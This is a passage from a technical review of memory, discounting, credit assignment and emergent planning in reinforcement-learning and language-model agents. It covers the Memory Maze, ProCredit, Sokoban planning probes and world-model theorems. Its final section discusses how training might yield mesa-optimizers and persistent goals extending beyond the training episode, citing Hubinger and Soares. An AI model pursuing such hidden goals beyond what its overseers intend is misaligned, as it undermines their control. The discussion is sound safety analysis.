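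Less extreme cuts to the gradient also matter. *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks* (2023) reports that a recurrent learner's predictions improved as the cut moved from 2 steps to 15. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) found that networks trained with truncated gradients to estimate future reward failed to ignore old observations that had no bearing on it.

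An alternative, real-time recurrent learning, carries the whole sum forward and updates it at each step. It requires a derivative of every number in the internal state with respect to every weight. A fully connected network with 128 numbers in its state has 16,384 recurrent weights, so it would update about 2.1 million derivatives per step for those weights alone. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber, 2023) applied the method to memory tasks in 3D environments. Its agent trained on fewer than 1.2 billion frames and matched or beat two well-known agents, IMPALA and R2D2, that had trained on 10 billion. The systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation.

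### The Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* introduced a harder test, the Memory Maze. Each episode has a new layout with three to six coloured objects. The agent sees a first-person view whose border shows the colour of the object to find. Touching that object earns a reward of 1, and the environment then picks another target. An agent that remembers where things are can take the shortest path to each target.

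Larger mazes require more memory. With perfect knowledge, an agent reaches about 35 targets in 1,000 steps in the smallest maze and 88 in 4,000 steps in the largest. Given the number of objects, it would return to the same object about every 86 steps in the smallest maze and every 274 in the largest.

The main agent, Dreamer, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined runs. It normally trains on sequences of 48 steps and resets its internal state to zero at the start of each. In a second version, the state carries over from one sequence to the next. In a third, the agent also learns to predict where the objects are, using information that the other versions do not receive. The table shows average scores, including later results from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026).

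| Player | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, state reset | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, carried over, also predicting object locations | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| R2I | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, still learning during the test | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
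| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Perfect knowledge | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |

Carrying the state over let the network train with information from before the start of each 48-step sequence, although gradients stopped at the sequence's edge in both versions. This was enough for a nearly perfect score in the smallest maze, so a network can learn to use memories older than its gradients reach. Carrying the state over helped very little in the largest maze, where memories had to last much longer.

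The version that also predicted object locations scored far higher in the larger mazes. The same network could evidently store more than it had learned to store through ordinary training. As with MERLIN's prediction loss, the learning signal came at every step, so the network didn't need gradients carried back over many steps. The extra information may also have helped in other ways.

IMPALA, which has no model of the environment, overtook the ordinary Dreamer agents in the two larger mazes. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* suggests that Dreamer's prediction training fills its memory with details the task doesn't require.

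*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) introduced R2I, which replaces Dreamer's recurrent network with a linear memory. R2I beat the human score in the three smaller mazes, although that score comes from ten episodes played by one person. The table shows R2I's results after 400 million training steps, four times as many as for the agents above it. After 100 million steps, it scored only 20.3 in the largest maze.

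Burchi and colleagues raised R2I's score in the largest maze from 42.0 to 54.1 by continuing to train it during each test episode. The agent updates its weights on what it has just seen, so the weights hold the layout of the maze until the episode ends and the agent discards the changes. Half of each batch comes from the original training data, which helps the agent avoid overfitting to a few early observations. In a simplified 2D maze, the same amount of extra training on old data alone made no difference, so the improvement came from the new observations. In the 3D maze, the benefit grew during the episode, and after 4,000 steps the agent was collecting 54 per cent more reward per step. Each episode with this extra training took about 39 minutes to run.

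### One discount factor for short and long episodes

Discounting can cause problems even when a task requires no memory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm while it searched for a hidden string of n bits. The agent sets the number of candidate strings the algorithm tries in each round. A known formula for this number, √(n/(n − f)), where f is the number of bits already correct, has the best possible growth rate. With 100 bits, it gives 1.4 when half are correct and 10 when one is still wrong. The formula depends only on current progress, so a reactive policy is good enough.

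Some searches finish much sooner than others, and a conventional discount factor consistently reduced performance when episode lengths differed a lot. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the end of a 50-step episode 61 per cent of its full weight, but the end of a 1,000-step episode only 0.004 per cent. An agent trained on both therefore takes the whole of the short episode into account, but only the beginning of the long one.

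Setting the discount factor to 1 solved the problem for DDQN, an algorithm that updates each estimate from one reward and its own estimate for the next step. It did not work for PPO, which learns from returns collected over many steps, because those returns became too noisy. If every reward carries independent noise of the same size, the noise in an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps is about 32 times that of a single reward, compared with about 7 times for a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting therefore reduces noise as well as giving early rewards more weight.

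The discount factor also determines whether gathering information is worthwhile. Suppose a T-maze cue lies k steps in the wrong direction. Going to see it adds 2k steps to the trip but doubles the chance of finding the reward, so the detour is worthwhile only if γ^{2k} is more than ½. With a discount factor of 0.99, that holds for cues up to 34 steps away, and with 0.9, for cues up to three steps away. The length of the corridor makes no difference, because it delays the reward equally with or without the detour.

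### One reward for a whole conversation

Language-model agents face long credit lengths in nearly every task. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that a model solving a hard mathematics problem may write 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before its answer is graded. An agent that browses the web or repairs software typically takes from 10 to over 100 turns, each with some text and an action. Episodes in one software experiment averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward is usually a single number at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

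A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. It then compares each attempt's reward R_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes everything in attempt i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every turn in those two gets a score of 1.62 and every turn in the other six gets −0.54. Training therefore makes all sixty-one turns of a failed attempt less likely, even if sixty were good and only one was bad. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

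With enough attempts, good turns should appear more often in successful runs, so their average credit should be positive. However, hidden information can prevent even this. Zhang's proof can be illustrated with an agent that has two tools. Suppose its choice always happens to match a hidden condition, and every run succeeds. The records would look the same whether tool A works in both conditions and tool B in only one, or the reverse. Yet choosing A raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by the same amount in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to restore the environment to the moment of choice and try both tools.

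*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs a task's automatic success checks partway through an attempt and rewards each turn for the change in the fraction of checks passed. Many tasks already come with such checks. In one example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others. One attempt reads the list of alarms and stops. Another moves the alarm and turns off one of the others. Both fail and get the same reward under GRPO, but the second passes two of the three checks.

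The researchers trained models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. With ProCredit, the models solved 71.5, 78.2 and 78.7 per cent of the standard test tasks, compared with 66.3, 72.8 and 75.0 per cent with GRPO. Adding the final progress to each attempt's overall score, without crediting particular turns, did not consistently improve results. So the timing of the agent's progress mattered as well as the amount.

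### The length tax

ProCredit doesn't discount. When Ma and colleagues tried a discount factor of 0.95, the largest model's success rate fell from 78.7 to 65.1 per cent. They explain this with a simple result that they call the length tax. Let D be the discounted value, seen from some turn, of all the rewards that arrive after a later point in the run. Inserting one extra turn at that point, without changing anything else, delays those rewards by a turn and turns D into γD. The earlier turn therefore loses

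$$(1 - \gamma)\,D$$

A discount factor of 0.95 reduces the value of future rewards by 5 per cent for each extra turn. The opening turn of a successful 8-turn run is therefore credited with 0.95⁷, or 70 per cent, of the final reward, while the opening turn of a successful 16-turn run is credited with 46 per cent. The reduction is the same whether an extra turn was wasted or spent on a careful check.

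When all attempts in a group succeed, they have equal overall scores and differ only in the credit for individual turns. The shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90 per cent of such groups with discounting, compared with between 5 and 16 per cent without it. Discounting thus trained the models to finish quickly. The table divides the test tasks by how often models trained with GRPO had solved them.

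| Model and discount factor | Easy: turns, success | Medium: turns, success | Hard: turns, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 1 | 18.4, 93.3% | 23.9, 73.8% | 33.7, 20.2% |
| 4 billion, 0.95 | 15.5, 92.6% | 20.2, 69.0% | 29.3, 17.9% |
| 9 billion, 1 | 16.4, 95.2% | 21.5, 78.7% | 31.2, 19.4% |
| 9 billion, 0.95 | 14.0, 88.6% | 18.0, 64.8% | 24.1, 9.8% |

With discounting, the 9-billion-parameter model took seven fewer turns on hard tasks and solved half as many of them. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps that these tasks needed. The turn counts fit this explanation but don't show which steps were removed, and the model also did worse on easy tasks.

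Another experiment suggests that the preference for short successes is only part of the cause. Discounting only in groups where every attempt succeeded lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's overall success rate from 78.2 to 73.6 per cent, while discounting in all groups lowered it to 68.2 per cent. The first change did not lower the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate.

Discounting especially penalizes turns that gather information, because they earn no immediate reward. Reading a list of alarms passes no checks, just as walking to the cue in the active T-maze brings no reward. ProCredit gives such a turn no reward of its own, but without discounting, the turn receives the same credit as the next one, so the agent has no reason to skip it.

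### When an agent summarises its own past

When a long task no longer fits in a language model's context, the agent can write a summary, delete the older text and continue from the summary. It then remembers the deleted text only through what it wrote, so choosing what to remember becomes one of its actions.

In a recurrent network, gradients can pass back from a later error to the step that stored the information, unless backpropagation is cut off before that step. A written summary blocks these gradients because it consists of separate words that the model chose, so the model learns to write better summaries only if good ones lead to more reward. Under GRPO, a summary gets the same score as everything else in the attempt.

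Such a signal can be very weak. Suppose attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time when the summary keeps a certain fact and 40 per cent when it omits it. The difference in success rates would reach twice its standard error only after about 48 attempts of each kind, and a real summary contains many facts. Discounting would make matters worse, since writing a summary takes time and makes no visible progress.

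*Self-Credit* (2026) trains agents to answer difficult questions by searching through documents. It uses the agent's own summaries to adjust how much credit different parts of an attempt receive, drawing on both successful and failed attempts. An earlier method, SUPO, also trains agents that summarise their context, but it has no special way to assign credit within an attempt. Another method, ECHO, keeps selected turns instead of writing a summary and takes its credit information only from successful attempts.

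Summaries can also be lists of numbers, which gradients can pass through. *Memo* (2025) trains agents to condense their history into such summaries and lets them look back at all the earlier ones. The paper compares this with a version that repeatedly merges the old summary into a new one. In a T-maze with a 2,000-step corridor, the merging version was much less stable. It sometimes reached a perfect score but never held it for three consecutive checks during training. Its gradients had to pass through every update between the junction and the cue, whereas Memo's could go straight to the summary that contained the cue.

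The coding-agent experiment compared runs with intact and blank notes after training to measure the value of written notes. Researchers could assign separate credit to the notes by making the same comparison during training, but this would require many extra runs.

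## When agents learn to plan ahead

An agent can have reason to plan even when it can see its whole environment, nothing happens by chance and nothing threatens it. The best-studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

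The Sokoban board shows the whole world state, so a reactive policy could in principle solve every solvable level. But the right move is hard to work out, because moves that look good are often wrong and Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on all large levels. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used a version in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 per step. An agent that places the three easiest boxes and traps the fourth gets about 3, while a full solution is worth about 14. The agent trained on 900,000 computer-generated levels and was tested on new ones, so memorised solutions were of little use.

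### Several rounds of computation per move

Mugan and MacIver gave their planning prey a map and a search algorithm, but Guez and colleagues gave their agent neither a model of the game nor a way to search it. It learned from reward alone. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, is recurrent, and its internal state has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. In one round of computation, a layer updates each square's numbers using those of the square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. The network has several such layers and runs the whole stack several times before each move. With three runs, or "ticks", the update is

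$$z_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(z_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

where i_t is the network's encoding of the current board. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, so it performs nine rounds of computation per move.

Extra rounds matter because detailed information spreads only a short distance in each one. The network needs several rounds to compute whether a box can reach a target on the far side of the board. Its internal state also carries over to the next move. Memory usually makes up for missing information, but here it lets the network continue an unfinished calculation instead of starting again.

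The table shows the percentage of new levels that each network solved after 20 million and after 1 billion training steps.

| Network | Design | 20 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, laid out like the board | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | Deep, memoryless | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | Memoryless | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Built to simulate future moves | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM | Recurrent, without the board's layout | 5 | 74 |
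| ATreeC | Built like a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Built like a route-planning algorithm | 12 | 56 |

The three networks with built-in planning machinery did worse than the DRC and both memoryless networks. The ResNet reached 96 per cent without memory, while the LSTM, which has memory, reached only 74 per cent, so memory was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score.

Repeating the computation was not essential either. A DRC with nine layers and one tick learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as DRC(3,3). It did slightly better on harder levels, at 94 per cent against 91.5. One layer with nine ticks was less effective, but it also had far fewer weights. Performance seems to depend on having enough computation per move and enough weights to use it.

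The larger DRC also generalised better to unfamiliar puzzles. When Guez and colleagues tested agents on levels with seven boxes instead of four, the success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for a DRC with one layer and one tick. We would expect this from an agent with a general procedure for solving levels, but well-trained reactions might generalise too.

### Reading the plan and changing it

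In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined what one such agent, a DRC(3,3), computes internally. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

One kind of linear probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. A second kind predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. Both kinds were far more accurate than probes that received the board, so the agent's internal state contained information about future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

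As with the decoded positions in ForageWorld, this alone doesn't establish planning. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan. For each possible answer k, such as "left" or "never", a trained probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k. Adding these to the numbers g that the network stores for a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction leading into the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent for edits to each layer, with randomly chosen weights as a control.

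| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to follow the long route.

These levels were simple, with only 25 hand-made layouts of each type plus rotated and mirrored copies. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on levels that an earlier DRC had failed to solve. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the network's internal state to send a box in a different direction worked 49 per cent of the time on average. When they tried all three alternative directions,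 at least one worked 82.5 per cent of the time.

The agent tended to ignore edits that would have trapped a box, for example by pushing it against a wall when the box later had to move away from that wall. The agent therefore does not automatically carry out an edited move. The corresponding figures for edits to the agent's own steps were only 7 and 21 per cent, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

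### Time to think

An agent that plans should benefit from more time. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. These "thinking steps" gave the network extra computation but no new information. The test used medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. The thinking steps raised the DRC's success rate on these levels by about 5 per cent, while an ordinary LSTM did not improve.

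Bush and colleagues found that the agent's plan improved over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks. The moves they decoded predicted the agent's later actions with steadily increasing accuracy. They also compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million training steps and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could decode its plans accurately.

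Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without those steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Thinking helped largely by preventing hasty pushes that could not be undone, which is the best evidence here that irreversibility makes planning worthwhile. A stricter test would be to train the same network on a version of Sokoban where the agent can also pull boxes. If irreversibility is the cause, plans should be shorter or weaker in that version.

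The agents also took extra time without being made to. They sometimes walked in a small loop without touching a box, even though each step reduced the reward by 0.1 in Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game. A two-step loop reduces the reward by 0.2, and finishing the level adds 10. Ignoring discounting, the loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points.

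Several results suggest that most of these loops served to gain time:

- Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of those early loops.
- Decoded plans were worse than usual when a loop began, with an accuracy score of 51 against 68 at comparable moments, and improved faster during loops than at other times.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent's next 30 or more moves were unchanged in at least 60 per cent of levels.
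- When they retrained the network with a cheaper action for standing still, the agent used it in place of many of the looping steps.

Some loops may still have been accidents. But the agent evidently learned from reward alone to delay acting while its plan was poor, even though no one specifically rewarded the delay.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process to individual weights. The internal state of DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the numbers represent future moves. A high number in a "box right" channel, for instance, means that the agent will push a box to the right when it is on that square. The network builds up a plan in these channels as follows:

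1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes mostly turn where they can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. If a route runs into one, the negative numbers spread back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
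4. Where two routes would send a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Separate channels hold moves for later, so the plan can send two boxes across the same square at different times.

To test whether the agent relied on these channels, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from earlier computation. This lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Some of the difference arose because there were more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the success rate by 41.3 per cent. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. Four other networks, trained from different starting points, had the same kinds of weights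 for extending routes and choosing between them.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, estimate the value of each and pick the best. They could not find these values in the network's internal state. Also, the levels that required more thinking from the network were not the ones that required more work from A*, a standard search algorithm.

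The 2025 results show the network representing two routes and settling on one, so it compares possible futures in at least a basic way. It usually settles on the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner. It does not seem to add up rewards, since the path channels contain no record of the penalty for each step.

### Which results depend on the network

Internal plans are not unique to the DRC. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, in DRCs with one tick per move, and in a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man game with ghosts that chase the player. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a ResNet's stored plan affected its moves, but their findings about thinking time applied only to the DRCs. Extra thinking time cannot help a ResNet because it has no memory and computes the same output every time it receives the same board.

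All these networks process the board square by square with shared weights, which suits a game where each move affects only neighbouring squares. The LSTM without this layout solved fewer levels and did not improve with thinking steps. Bush and colleagues say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The learned procedure also has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the DRC to boards larger than those it had trained on and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor up to 15 × 15 squares but none that were 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

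### What success at many goals requires

The weights that extend routes represent where a box ends up after a push. The Sokoban agent therefore learned part of a model of its environment, although it was not trained to predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents must contain such a model to succeed at a wide enough range of goals.

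Their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole world state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

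Under these conditions, the agent's choices reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An estimate P̂ based only on those choices has an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often an action will succeed. For example, a robot stands on an icy path where a step forward works with probability 0.3. It must press one of two buttons, then attempt the step 20 times, returning to the same spot in between. If it presses red, it achieves its goal if at most k steps work. If it presses blue, more than k must work. The probability that at most five steps work is 0.42, and the probability that at most six work is 0.61, so an ideal robot presses blue for every k up to 5 and red from 6 upwards. Anyone who sees where its choice changes from blue to red can infer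 that the step works about six times in 20, without seeing the robot take one.

Deeper goals allow more attempts and so a finer estimate. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for trying the action in the right state and one for the result, and the button press takes another, so 20 attempts require a depth of 41. For a transition with probability 0.3, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth, n | Shortfall, δ | Largest possible error |
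|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 41 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 401 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 401 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must contain a fairly accurate model if the goals are deep enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At a depth of 401 and a shortfall of 0.1, the possible error for a transition with probability 0.001 is 0.0024, more than twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat that event as impossible and still meet the conditions.

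An agent concerned only with the next step doesn't need such a model. If a robot's goal is to be one place further on after its next action, it should step forward whether the step works 10 or 90 per cent of the time. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no useful bound on any transition probability. Whether an agent needs a model therefore depends on the depth of its goals. Even in an episode of 100,000 steps, it would never need one if every goal concerned only the next step.

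One experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training experience could handle goals of greater depth n, and the average error of the models recovered from them fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The models were accurate on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions.

Nayebi proves a version that requires only good average performance and also covers agents that choose at random. The average error in this version has two parts. One shrinks as the number of attempts grows, while the other is proportional to the agent's average shortfall and remains no matter how deep the goals are. An agent may also need to know only part of its environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent that does well on deep tasks involving a limited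 set of actions must contain a model of what those actions do.

None of this explains the Sokoban agent, which has only one kind of goal and cannot reach every state from every other, since some pushes are irreversible. Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death could create pressure to learn a model, because an animal that cannot try again has to succeed the first time. But death is also irreversible, so their theorem would not cover an environment that included it.

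### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole world state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the shortfall δ must be below ½, because an agent that pressed red or blue by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about a world model.

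The extension to partial observability is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Since the goals have no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and try the right action as often as necessary. The agent has to know which result is more likely in order to press the right button, but after that it needs no skill and doesn't even need to know where it is.

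The goals in this proof refer to the true world state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent that saw every state as the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if reaching a goal slowly counted for less, since wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

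Nayebi defines success by what the agent observes and reaches a different conclusion. Two environments can differ in ways that never affect the observations, so good performance cannot in general reveal the true transition probabilities, but it can show that the agent distinguishes likely observations from unlikely ones. Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities either, because an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To find the probability, one can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance until the agent switches.

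These theorems concern what an agent knows about the effects of its actions, whereas the memory separation theorem of Yamin and colleagues concerns what the agent must remember about which environment it is in.

### Having a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table could make the robot's choices on the icy path, with "blue" for every k from 0 to 5 and "red" for the rest. Their method would recover the probability of a successful step from this table to within about one part in 20. But the robot would only be looking up an answer, without representing or comparing any futures. Training could have filled in the table by trial and error.

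A table becomes impractical when the agent has to handle every possible goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that succeeds at goals it has never encountered must therefore compute something when it acts, but that computation need not be planning. On the icy path, the robot could multiply 0.3 by the number of attempts and compare the result with k, which would nearly always give the right button without simulating any steps.

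The method also uses only the agent's choices, so it cannot distinguish a planner from a lookup table that makes the same choices. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the agent and change the part that would do the planning. In a 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the Sokoban network's route-extending weights by 1.4. This made its longer routes stable, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level even though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

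## Whether memory and long horizons lead to persistent goals

The Sokoban agent keeps pushing boxes towards targets until a level ends, and it tends to ignore edits to its plan that would trap a box. When the level ends, the environment resets, and nothing from that level affects what the agent does in the next. An agent can therefore remember and plan without pursuing any one target for long.

### What counts as a persistent goal

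A persistent goal is one that keeps directing an agent's actions through delays, interruptions and changed circumstances. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque argue that a committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can.

Training can store a target in an agent's weights, as in Sokoban, and the target is then the same in every episode. An agent can also receive or infer a target and hold it in memory, as a language model does with an instruction in its context, and erasing the memory then removes the target. A beyond-episode goal is a persistent goal about what happens after the episode over which training rewards the agent, and it can be held in the weights or in memory.

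An agent can keep steering towards a fixed target without memory. A thermostat set to 20 degrees doesn't remember earlier temperatures, but it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window and carries on as before after a power cut. However, it has only one response, so if the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal. Nobody trained it, so there is no training episode for its goal to extend beyond.

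For the whole length of the corridor, an agent in a T-maze remembers a cue that indicates where the treasure is, but an agent rewarded for avoiding the treasure could store the same cue and turn the other way. The weights determine how an agent uses the cue, so a probe that reads it from memory does not reveal the agent's goal. The treasure-seeking agent may also be unable to get around an unexpected wall, and it loses the cue when the episode ends.

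A language-model assistant might run out of context halfway through renaming a thousand files, reread its notes, continue, and try another method if the first one fails. This is a persistent goal held in memory, and deleting the instruction and the notes would remove it. The assistant should also stop if the user cancels the job, although Cohen and Levesque's condition, taken literally, would require it to continue because the job is neither finished nor impossible. If the job lasts longer than the episodes the assistant trained on, the assistant has a beyond-episode goal in the literal sense, but the user can withdraw it.

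### Four steps from memory to goals

The argument that environments which reward memory will also produce beyond-episode goals depends on four claims:

1. The environment rewards memory, and training produces a memory that the agent uses.
2. The memory holds a target as well as facts.
3. The target keeps directing the agent's actions when obstacles arise.
4. The target concerns what happens after the episode.

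Good evidence shows that some environments reward memory and that some trained agents use it, but this evidence is mostly about remembered facts. In Yamin and colleagues' theorem, for example, the agent can always see its goal and has to remember which hidden version of the environment it is in.

An agent needs to hold a target in memory only if targets vary between episodes and the current observation doesn't show which one applies. Training under these conditions also teaches the agent to replace its targets. In the chain of T-mazes, an agent that held on to an old cue after seeing a new one would fail. Training that requires memory can therefore make an agent's targets easier to change, at least when the change is signaled as it was in training.

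An agent's behaviour in training may not show which goal it is pursuing, even when it is clearly pursuing one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes an environment where the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp always lights ten seconds later. The agent earns reward when the lamp lights. An agent whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but an agent that has learned to press the button already earns full reward, so training puts little pressure on its goal to change. The two agents would behave differently only if someone cut the wire between the button and the lamp.

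### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues also asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, their term for a network that searches for good actions according to an objective of its own. Such a network can use its objective to choose actions when it meets new obstacles, as the third claim requires.

Their main argument concerns variety. Suppose there are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of these, and training has to divide the rest among the N situations. The network, however, can apply all of its own search to whichever situation it faces. The total for each situation is

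$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, which raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 200 situations, the best x is 100, which doubles the total from 50 to 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It exaggerates the effect when situations have much in common, because training on one situation then also helps with others.

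They give several other conditions, and some of the experiments on trained agents bear on them:

| Condition | Why it should favour search | Related result |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Search can find a new answer for each task | Networks trained on 10,000 random tasks could learn new ones, while those trained on 100 mostly could not |
| Pressure for compact solutions | A general maze-solver can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze | The Sokoban network extends routes with the same weights on every square |
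| Reachability | Each small change to the network has to improve its performance, or nearly so | Some networks never learned to explore a gambling machine, where a little exploration was worse than none |
| Capacity | A larger network can carry out more kinds of computation | The larger Sokoban network coped better with extra boxes |
| Statefulness | A network that saves intermediate results can continue a calculation later | The Sokoban agent's plan improved when it had time to think |

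These results fit the conditions but don't test them directly, and several concern learning or exploration rather than search. Statefulness also doesn't seem necessary, since Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a memoryless ResNet. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a network that keeps its state between episodes completely hypothetical. Coding agents that reread their own notes after losing their context now come close to this.

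These training conditions make a learned search more likely, but they don't determine how far into the future its objective extends. For example, a network can search thoroughly for a way to finish the current level without having a goal that extends beyond it.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that persistent goals follow almost automatically from success at long tasks. Difficult projects run into surprises, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would rarely reach its original target. A successful system must therefore keep returning to some target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about what happens inside the system. In this sense, a chess program wants checkmate if it wins no matter how its opponent plays.

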